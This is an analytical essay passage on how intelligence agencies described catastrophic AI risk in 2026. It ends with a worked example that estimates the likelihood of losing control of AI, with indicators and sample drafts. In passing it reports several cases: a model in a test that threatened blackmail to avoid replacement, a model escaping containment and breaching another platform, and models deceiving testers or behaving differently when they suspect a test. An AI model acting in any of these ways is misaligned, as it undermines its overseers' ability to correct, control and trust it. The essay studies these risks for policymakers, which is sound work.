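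ODNI offered policymakers more information in a classified setting, so a secret estimate may exist. A reader can't tell from the public text whether the analysts never studied the likelihood, studied it and found it negligible, or put their assessment in a classified paper.

In the months that followed, the CIA continued to adopt AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that its director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not "wait for a risk-free approach". That fits the assessment's emphasis on leadership, but the administration had been promoting American leadership in AI long before March.

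### The Five Eyes warning

ODNI did not mention AI in the assessment's pages on cyber threats. Three months later, on 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a statement devoted to AI, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. Six agency heads signed the statement, two of them American. They expected the most advanced AI models to exceed what industry foresaw and to transform both attack and defence, and they wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

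The agencies did not say what would happen in those months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the phrase to mean the time until models with advanced hacking skills became publicly available. It could also mean the time until the models exceed industry's expectations or criminals use them widely. Near the end of the statement, the agencies made a different claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), did name the cause as AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

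A version that colleagues could score might have read, "By 31 December 2026, anyone will be able to rent or download an AI model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help." The agencies could then have assigned it a likelihood.

Later events were broadly consistent with the warning. In October, AI uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs millions of websites, and governments and companies took sites offline to repair them. That account comes from senators' 17 November letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). But the warning did not define the event it predicted, so nobody can say whether the agencies were right about the timing.

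The agencies were much clearer about what to do. They told business leaders to limit outside access to their systems, install security updates faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten controls on who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. Giving such advice is part of a cyber security agency's job, so the rule against advocacy hardly restricts it.

The missing probability also matters less for this kind of advice. The agencies conceded that none of the measures was new, and a company should update its software and rehearse for a breach even if AI improves slowly. "Months, not years" would be of little help to a government deciding whether to restrict AI development, which is a far more expensive step.

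Five months after the statement, the senators told Clayton that the country's defences were "not keeping pace". They asked the White House task force on AI, which he chairs, to bring together AI developers, security companies, operators of critical infrastructure and federal agencies. One problem, they wrote, is that testing and installing a repair across connected systems can take weeks or months. Their letter suggests that the danger persisted after the June advice, but it doesn't show how many organisations had followed that advice.

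### The comparison with 9/11

The House Intelligence Committee oversees the agencies and hears from them in secret, so its reports can reflect the agencies' concerns. At the end of August, the committee warned that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster with an impact like that of 9/11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

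Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had advised the Biden White House on AI, made the comparison as a witness. He recalled the 9/11 Commission's finding that the government had not taken seriously a threat outside its usual categories and had not connected information held in different agencies. He told the committee that AI presents a similar challenge "in its own way".

A failure of imagination was only part of the problem in 2001. Analysts had imagined an attack, and an item in the President's Daily Brief that August was headlined "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", but it gave no date or likelihood for one. People have also imagined many AI catastrophes, but policymakers lack a judgement of which ones are likely enough to act on. Citing a "failure of imagination" doesn't provide that judgement. The phrase could be used to support a warning about almost anything,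 and doubting the warning can itself look like a failure of imagination.

International Business Times quotes the committee's report on familiar dangers. AI helps adversaries run cyber operations, produce propaganda and gather information quickly, with little money or training. Buchanan proposed that the United States keep investing in AI and deny China the same capabilities. That might reduce the danger from Chinese systems, but it would not reduce the danger from an American system that its makers could not control.

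Within weeks, a congressional hearing on 23 September considered a very different remedy, examining whether the United States and China could reach a binding, verifiable agreement on catastrophic AI risks. No public evidence connects the hearing to the committee's report.

### Two questions for the director of national intelligence

After that hearing, Representative Ro Khanna asked the intelligence agencies for formal assessments. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China. He put two questions to Clayton, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026):

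- How well could the United States respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system?
- What do Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand about catastrophic AI risks, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend?

Analysts routinely judge what foreign leaders believe, so the question about Xi is ordinary intelligence work. The answer would also help anyone negotiating an agreement. The question about America's ability to respond is less usual for agencies that mainly study other countries, and answering it would require help from AI companies and domestic departments.

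Khanna did not ask how likely a loss of control is, so Clayton could answer both questions in full without giving Congress an estimate. Khanna also urged the agencies to develop ways to monitor China's leading AI laboratories, and that monitoring might eventually produce useful indicators.

No answer appears to have become public by early December, though Clayton may have sent a classified one. Within a week of the news of Khanna's request, Clayton took on a second job leading AI policy at the White House, which covers broad domestic technology and economic questions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Any assessment of whether the country could cope with a loss of control would now be partly an assessment of Clayton's own policy. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have since written to him under both titles (Senate Commerce Committee,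 *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

The government's AI testers may also have become less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An analyst estimating the chance of losing control of an American model would probably rely on that centre's tests.

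### The MI6 speech and the CIA director's reply

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave the most direct public warning of the year. In a speech in Qatar, she said her service was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks". She said AI "might accelerate access to the development of chemical, biological, or autonomous weapons", as well as attacks on critical infrastructure and on the cryptography that society depends on (Faisal, 2026, *MI6 Chief Warns AI Poses 'Potentially Catastrophic Risks'*).

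That sentence describes several threats with one "might", a word the British government discourages in intelligence assessments. A cyberattack that shuts down a power station is far more likely than an engineered pandemic and would kill far fewer people, so a minister would need separate estimates for the two.

Metreweli also spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. She wanted mechanisms to stop AI capabilities from growing "beyond our ability to oversee or control them", according to the Associated Press report in Claims Journal's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' And Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). She gave no timing more specific than "imminent". Under a broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, because programmers use AI to write code for the next model. Specialists could reasonably disagree about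 whether a stricter version, in which each system designs a more capable successor without human help, is months or decades away.

Metreweli (2026) was more precise about the war in Ukraine than about AI. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she told the same audience that the "most likely scenario remains grinding attrition at huge cost". She could base that judgement on nearly five years of fighting, but had no comparable evidence for AI.

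Metreweli told her audience that MI6 works with AI laboratories and has an "unusual and privileged view" of the danger. Listeners could not tell which of her claims rested on secret intelligence and which on what the laboratories had told her. It would be unfair to hold her to the full analytic standards, because she was giving a speech rather than an intelligence assessment and MI6 mainly collects secrets. But a confidence level with a sentence of explanation would have helped.

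Other British officials have given just as few figures. In his November *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, Jones (2026) listed an "exponential rise in AI driven offensive cyber-attacks" among the threats facing the country but gave no rate. He also described how KGB officers in London in the early 1980s counted the lights left on late at the Ministry of Defence, on the theory that more lights meant a planned attack. He doubted that this was ever a good indicator of British intentions, and he did not suggest a better indicator for AI.

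*UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that Metreweli asked developers to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to give defenders priority when a model has serious offensive abilities, and to keep a person at the point of decision. She also proposed crisis hotlines and incident reporting with China. She called the release of a model that anyone can download "a one-way door." The case for testing before release is strongest for these models, because a developer who later finds a dangerous ability can't take back the copies.

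Ratcliffe responded the same day at a defence conference in California. He spoke of AI's ability to solve problems in disease, food and water. "It's like any technology," he said, adding that the aim is to make sure people direct it towards "the right things". He neither disputed nor endorsed Metreweli's warning.

In June he had sounded far more alarmed, saying it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the top models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to AFP's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). The comparison suggests enormous harm but gives no indication of how likely it is. It also fits his wish to adopt AI quickly, since a government that believes a technology is that powerful will want it before its rivals get it. If the CIA's view of the danger changed between June and December, Ratcliffe did not explain why.

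Ratcliffe added to the confusion by calling AI "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for all AI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, contrasts this with researchers' long-standing use of "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. An American official who warned of "the risks of super intelligence" could now mean faulty chatbots or human extinction.

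It is too early to say what the speech will lead to. Metreweli said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. Some related steps came before the speech, so they did not result from it. In October, the AI company Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. In December, earlier in the week of the speech, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could outrun human control and revealed that an "AI-enabled" cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. King Charles presented industry executives with principles for responsible development the same week.

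| Statement in 2026 | Event | Likelihood | Confidence | Time frame | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI, March | Loss of control, undefined | None | None | Mainly one year | None |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June | AI transforms hacking and defence | Expected, no figure | None | "Months" | None |
| House committee, August | A disaster like 9/11 | "Could" | None reported | None reported | None reported |
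| Metreweli, December | Several kinds of attack, and loss of control | "Might" | None reported | Self-improvement "imminent" | None reported |

### Whether the restraint is justified

The journalist Ken Klippenstein thinks the American agencies are roughly right about AI risk. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026), he argues that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there", and that the agencies recognise this while almost everyone else is promoting their own interests. AI companies profit from attention, and some would gain from rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Well-known critics of those companies also have interests, because they favour models that anyone can download.

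He quotes three passages from ODNI's threat assessment and calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies say about AI's dangers. He lists what they omit: "No human extinction, no superintelligence, no machine uprising." The Department of Homeland Security's assessment lists disinformation, cybercrime, radicalisation, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and tampering with AI's safety controls, nearly all of which existed before AI. He also cites the RAND Corporation, a Pentagon-funded think tank, which described AI as "adding entropy and chaos to already-wicked problems that humans face".

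Klippenstein has a good case for concentrating on familiar threats. Analysts forecast best when they have past cases to work from, and there is little good evidence that they can foresee new technologies. A catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, so it has no base rate. An official probability would carry the authority of the whole intelligence community but might rest on the opinions of a few engineers. American agencies also face legal limits on collecting information about Americans, and American companies build many of the most advanced models.

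ODNI warned of new threats from AI, not only of old ones made worse. Two of the three passages Klippenstein quotes concern such new threats, namely human control of machines and the risk of AI autonomy. He also missed a sentence at the start of the chapter on technology, where ODNI wrote that AI and quantum computing "open up new risks" that "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". The Homeland Security document he cites dates from the autumn of 2024, which is old for a document about AI.

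Magnifying an old threat can also be catastrophic. If AI tripled the chance that an engineered virus will kill a million people by 2035, from 2 to 6 percent, the expected loss would rise from 20,000 to 60,000 deaths. RAND's remark about entropy is not reassuring either, because RAND added that AI could cause such chaos without becoming superintelligent.

How much the agencies' silence reveals depends on how likely they would be to speak up if they were worried. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent chance that analysts privately consider a loss of control a serious risk. Suppose also that a public report about the next year would omit any likelihood 95 percent of the time if they did, and 99 percent of the time if they didn't. After reading the report, the reader should put the chance at:

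(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.096

On those invented figures, the silence is very weak evidence, lowering the chance only from 10 to 9.6 percent. If worried analysts would have spoken up half the time, it would lower the chance to about 5 percent. Klippenstein notes that spy agencies often inflate threats, so he could argue for the larger drop because their silence is then more reassuring. However, the administration wanted American companies to lead in AI, so officials also had a reason to play the danger down. There is no public evidence that anyone pressed the analysts to do so.

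The opposite view is that saying nothing about likelihood is a failure to warn. Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and they can use low confidence ratings when evidence is weak. ODNI had public evidence to discuss in March. In a 2025 test that Anthropic designed to leave blackmail as a last resort, its model Claude Opus 4 usually threatened to expose an engineer's affair if he replaced it. The test was artificial, but analysts could have explained what it implied and which future test results would worry them more.

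People outside government have spoken more openly. Lin reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors in October of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, and that one of its senior safety researchers puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above one in ten. Companies have a legal incentive to list as many risks as possible for investors, and one researcher's opinion is not an assessment. Still, Anthropic's warning was more explicit than what the intelligence agencies told Congress in public.

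Browne (2026), a member of the House of Lords, writes that humanity has been lucky with nuclear weapons and cannot expect the same luck with AI beyond its control, because it would get no second chance at avoiding extinction. The severity of that outcome is a strong reason to want an estimate of its likelihood, but it isn't evidence that the likelihood is high or low.

Buchanan's point that the information is scattered may be the best argument against the agencies' restraint. Foreign intelligence agencies watch Chinese laboratories, the Commerce Department's centre tests models, and the companies know most about their own systems. Each can fairly say that answering the whole question is someone else's job. Clayton's two jobs put him in a good position to combine the evidence, but they also give him a stake in the answer.

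Because the evidence is weak, the agencies can reasonably give a wide range of probabilities with low confidence, and perhaps keep the details secret. But they should still tell policymakers whether anyone has looked at the question. Even by writing "We have not assessed how likely this is," they would have told Congress that the work remained to be done.

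## Worked example: an assessment of losing control of AI

In December 2026, a minister would have found no public official estimate of how likely a catastrophic loss of control of AI was. An analyst could still write a one-page assessment from published evidence, like the example below for a British minister. The survey results in the example are real, but the analyst's own estimate, the indicator thresholds and the decision dates are illustrative.

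### Defining the event

People can lose control of an AI system without anyone being hurt. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The analyst therefore needs a harm threshold as well as a date:

"By 31 December 2030, an AI system that its operators have tried and failed to stop will have killed at least a million people."

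This wording excludes a terrorist who builds a virus with an obedient AI, because the terrorist controls the AI. It also excludes a takeover in which few people die. The date falls in a year that forecasting panels have also asked about, and it is near enough to matter for decisions due in 2027. A panel of AI evaluators and public health officials could judge whether the event had happened, which would be impossible if the threshold were human extinction.

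### What experts and forecasters have estimated

Nobody appears to have surveyed experts on exactly this event, so the analyst has to work from similar questions.

The oldest useful figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions) made forecasts and then debated them. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the question in the table. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question.

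*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the newest expert figures in May and June 2026, when it surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

| Study | Question | Sample | Central estimate | Spread |
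|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 169 forecasters | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% | Middle 90% of answers above zero: about 1 in a million to 37% |
| 2023 researcher survey | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no date | 1,321 researchers | 5% | Middle 90%: 0 to 70% |
| 2025 Delphi study | A given AI risk causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years | 272 experts | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Lower for the other six |
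| LEAP, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | Panel of over 300 experts | 0.3% | Medians of 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid |
| AI models, 2026 | Same as the 2023 survey | 241 models | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5 to 15.8% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the dates. LEAP's experts gave 0.3 percent by 2030 but 5 percent by 2100, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports. Suppose the researchers in 2023 also had the year 2100 in mind, and the yearly risk is constant. Their 5 percent then implies a risk over four years of:

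1 − 0.95^(4/77) ≈ 0.27%

A 5 percent estimate with no end date and a 0.3 percent estimate for 2030 can therefore reflect much the same belief, although the two questions cover different harms.

In the Delphi study, $100 billion in losses was enough for a risk to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more damage than that. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the real total would be lower. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts gave no more than a one in four chance by 2031 to an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Unless the risks overlap heavily, the two groups of experts disagree even about fairly modest disasters.

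Critics also doubt that the 2023 survey represents the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was among roughly 20,000 people invited. He declined because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In response to a related complaint, AI Impacts' *FAQ* states that at least 95 percent of respondents received each type of question mentioning extinction. This rules out the possibility that only a keen minority of respondents were asked about extinction, but about six in seven of the people invited did not take part in the survey.

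The form of the question also affects how worried researchers seem. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent prioritised existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation. The analyst should use the first survey for likelihood and the second as a reason not to write that "AI researchers fear extinction".

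The AI models' answers need even more care because Kauk doubts that they are independent judgements, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Counting them as 241 extra experts would partly count the human surveys twice. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked four leading models about the kind of catastrophe covered by LEAP, and their median forecast was a 0.47 percent chance by 2030. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this extends to unusual ones. The models' forecast is a reasonable check on the experts' figure, though nobody has scored either on an event like this.

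### Whether the threat is improbable at all

An analyst who classifies loss of control of AI as "low-probability, high-impact" is taking a position on a disputed probability. On the US intelligence probability scale, LEAP's estimate of 0.3 percent is too low for any official term, while the AI models' estimate of 10 percent is "very unlikely". Some specialists give estimates that would count as a "roughly even chance".

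Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano began a lecture in Toronto in November with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

A minister can't tell from that sentence alone how likely the threat is or what it would involve. "High" could mean 10 percent or 70 percent. In Staffordshire's emergency planning, it means 5 to 25 percent. "Takeover" could mean that machines kill everyone or that officials accept the machines' advice without scrutiny. It is also unclear whether the risk assumes that governments do nothing.

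Christiano filled most of these gaps immediately. He explained that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and an American president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. He found "high" hard to define, but put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, which would lower the risk, though he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high.

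A week later he gave a figure for a shorter period. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. A steady 10 percent a year would come to 27 percent over three years:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

An even chance over three years works out to about 21 percent a year. The two statements are consistent, because the 50 percent estimate assumes full speed and he expects much of the danger to come later. But a colleague who quoted "10 percent" and "50 percent" together without the conditions would make him look confused.

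Press coverage can also easily omit the conditions. The headline of *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the lectures as ringing a "three-year alarm bell", which keeps the date but leaves out the probability. In September, Christiano had spoken of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That wording is too vague to show whether he had become more worried by November.

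An analyst can use Christiano's estimate without endorsing the policy he favours. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and that he was speaking as a private citizen.

### Whether to give the minister a number

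Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the odds of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid impact from physics. AI extinction has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates rest on forecasters' judgement, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of odds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says there is "no scientific way" to determine the chance.

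Estimates of the risk vary widely, even among people who have tried hard to agree. In one experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

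RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, examines how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geo-engineering, without estimating the probability. It concludes that an AI system would need to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, win people's help or hide from them, and survive without human maintenance. Klippenstein stresses the physical and operational constraints on all three routes. The RAND approach gives analysts conditions to watch for, but a minister can't use it to compare AI with a pandemic or a flood.

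The best reply to both is that a minister who has to make a decision can't avoid relying on a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs £2 billion and would cut the chance of our million-death event by a quarter. At the transport planners' figure of £2 million per death prevented, the measure breaks even at a likelihood of:

£2 billion / (0.25 × 1,000,000 × £2 million) = 0.4%

A minister who rejects the measure because no estimate is reliable is acting as if the chance were below 0.4 percent, unless the minister has another reason to reject it, such as doubt that it would work. Leaving the number out hides that assumption from anyone who might challenge it.

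The same calculation shows that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about very expensive measures, for which a disputed probability is a poor basis. A £50 billion restriction with the same effect would break even at 10 percent, so the choice would depend on whose estimate the minister believed. A disputed probability can still justify cheap precautions. A £50 million measure would break even at 0.01 percent, and all the central estimates in the table would justify it.

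*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a chapter on estimating existential hazards, reviews techniques from opinion polls to fault trees. It finds benefits and limits in each and recommends using them more widely.

Policymakers also have their own thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that, in a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, 61 percent thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the level they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. If officials already compare the danger with a threshold, an explicit estimate would serve them better than a private guess.

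### From the evidence to an estimate

The analyst can build an illustrative estimate from two views. For the panel view, they start with LEAP's 0.3 percent. They raise that figure because a million deaths is a much lower threshold than a tenth of humanity, then lower it because the estimate counts only systems that people can't stop, and settle on 0.5 percent.

For the worried view, the analyst starts from Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent and lowers it to a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover by the end of 2030, because governments may slow development. The analyst then assumes that half of all takeovers would kill at least a million people by that date, which gives a 20 percent chance of a takeover that deadly.

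The analyst gives the panel view a weight of 90 percent and takes the weighted mean, the safer rule for a severe threat:

(0.9 × 0.005) + (0.1 × 0.20) = 0.0245

The result is about 2.5 percent, or 1 in 40. More than four-fifths of it comes from the worried minority's view. Giving that view a weight of 5 percent would lower the estimate to 1.5 percent, and a weight of 30 percent would raise it to 6.4 percent. The analyst should keep this calculation in a note that the minister can ask to see, because the weight affects the estimate more than any other input.

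There are reasons not to set that weight at zero. Some of the worried specialists have worked inside the leading companies and may know more than the panel. LEAP's experts also answered before the Hugging Face breach. But people who expect disaster may be more likely to choose careers in AI safety, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Signs to watch

Four signs bear on whether people are keeping control. The thresholds are illustrative.

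| Indicator | Position in late 2026 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A model evades shutdown outside a test | One model has escaped containment and breached another company | Operators fail to stop a model for 24 hours |
| Models deceive their testers | Developers and government testers have caught models doing so | The rate doubles within a year on the same tests |
| Models behave worse when they think nobody is watching | Newer models often suspect that they are in a test | Testers find a clear gap in models from two companies |
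| AI carries out AI research | AI does a growing share, with people still directing much of it | AI completes most month-long projects at a leading company without help |

The threshold for evading shutdown has to be higher than "a model escapes". That indicator was already met in July, so the minister would learn nothing new from it in March.

The assessment should consider deception and test awareness together. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being deceptive, and an honest model passes a test 98 percent of the time. If a deceptive model doesn't recognise the test and passes 40 percent of the time, a pass cuts the chance of deception to about 4 percent. If it usually recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to about 9 percent. A fall in the rate of deception found in tests is therefore good news only if models haven't become better at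 recognising tests.

The share of AI research that is automated matters because automation could shorten the time available to respond. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It describes a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Companies measure the share themselves, so the analyst should ask them to agree on one definition.

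The length of software tasks that AI can complete is more useful for judging whether LEAP's slow or rapid scenario is coming true than as a fifth indicator of losing control. It measures ability, which can grow without any loss of control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The experts' 2030 estimate is about twelve times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

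No list of signs is likely to settle the argument soon. The 22 forecasters looked for questions whose answers by 2030 might change their minds, but the answer to one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.

### Two drafts to avoid

A cautious office might send the minister this:

"Advanced AI presents both opportunities and challenges. A serious loss of control remains unlikely in the near term, but we cannot rule it out. Expert opinion varies, and some scenarios involve significant loss of life. We continue to monitor developments with partners."

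This assessment is too vague to be proved wrong. "Unlikely" could mean a 0.3 percent chance or a 30 percent chance, and "significant" could mean fifty deaths or human extinction. It also leaves the minister with no decision to make.

A frightened office might send this:

"AI is about to slip its leash. The people who build it admit that it could kill us all, and there is a high risk of a takeover within three years. Models already lie to their makers. We will get no second chance, and ministers must act now."

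Most of these statements have some basis, which makes the draft more misleading than an outright invention. The analyst has used "high risk" without the conditions attached to it, presented test results as if they showed what models do everywhere, and left out the many forecasters who think the danger is small. "Must act now" is advocacy, and it doesn't name an action.

### The final text

"There is a remote chance, about 1 in 40, that an AI system beyond human control will kill at least a million people by 31 December 2030. Plausible estimates run from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5, and the worst outcomes include human extinction. We have low confidence in these figures because nothing like this has happened and experts disagree about how fast AI will improve. Most forecasters favour the low end, but some people who build these systems favour the high end. We would raise the estimate if a model evaded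 shutdown for a day, deceived testers more often or behaved worse when it thought nobody was watching, or if AI ran most research at a leading company. We would lower it if none of these had happened by 2029. Ministers are due to decide by March whether to require tests before release, and by June whether to fund an emergency shutdown plan. Each would take a year to set up."

| Clause | Why the analyst wrote it |
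|---|---|
| "a remote chance, about 1 in 40" | The official term fits 2.5 percent, and the odds stop the minister from reading "remote" as one in a million |
| "an AI system beyond human control" | It keeps out criminals who use obedient AI, a danger that needs its own estimate |
| "at least a million people by 31 December 2030" | Colleagues can check whether it happened |
| "from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5" | It shows that 1 in 40 is an average of two very different views |
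| "the worst outcomes include human extinction" | A million deaths is the minimum, and a minister could mistake it for the forecast |
| "low confidence in these figures because" | The minister learns what is missing, and that the pace of AI progress will become clearer while the lack of a precedent may not |
| "Most forecasters … but some people who build these systems" | It records the dissent and tells the minister whom to question |
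| "We would raise … We would lower" | The analysts commit themselves in advance to changing their minds in either direction |
| "due to decide by March … by June" | It ties the estimate to real choices without recommending one |
| "Either would take a year to set up" | The minister can work out what a delay would cost |

The numbers would still need an exception to the British rules.

### What a sceptic and a worried expert would still object to

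A sceptic would first object to the 10 percent weight, which no survey or calculation produced. Without it, the estimate falls from 1 in 40 to 1 in 200. The sceptic could add that the text doesn't mention how some people who build AI gain attention or investment by describing it as immensely powerful. A third objection is that mentioning extinction, for which the evidence is weakest, may leave the minister remembering little else. The analyst can only partly answer this last objection, by pointing out that leaving out the worst outcome would mislead the minister about severity.

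The sceptic might also object that the assessment would not be discredited if 2030 passed without a loss of control, so the indicators need thresholds that colleagues can check sooner.

A worried expert would first question the definition of the event. It excludes a takeover in which nobody dies, which Christiano says would still end human self-determination. It also excludes a system that escaped in 2030 and killed a million people in 2032. The analyst could add a second estimate for a takeover without mass deaths, but this would make the page longer.

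The expert would also think the preparations are too slow. If the risk over the next year is near 10 percent, a shutdown plan approved in June 2027 and ready a year later would come too late for the most urgent danger. And a model that deceived its testers well enough might trigger none of the indicators.

The worried expert's strongest complaint concerns the million deaths. At 1 in 40, a million deaths gives an expected loss of 25,000. But suppose one in ten such events ended in human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, extinction alone would add:

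0.025 × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 20,000,000 deaths

On that assumption, nearly all of the expected loss comes from an outcome that the text covers in six words. The sceptic would reply that nobody has good evidence for the "one in ten". To satisfy both sides, an analyst could give extinction its own line, with its own range and an even lower confidence rating, so that the minister can see how much of the expected loss depends on it.
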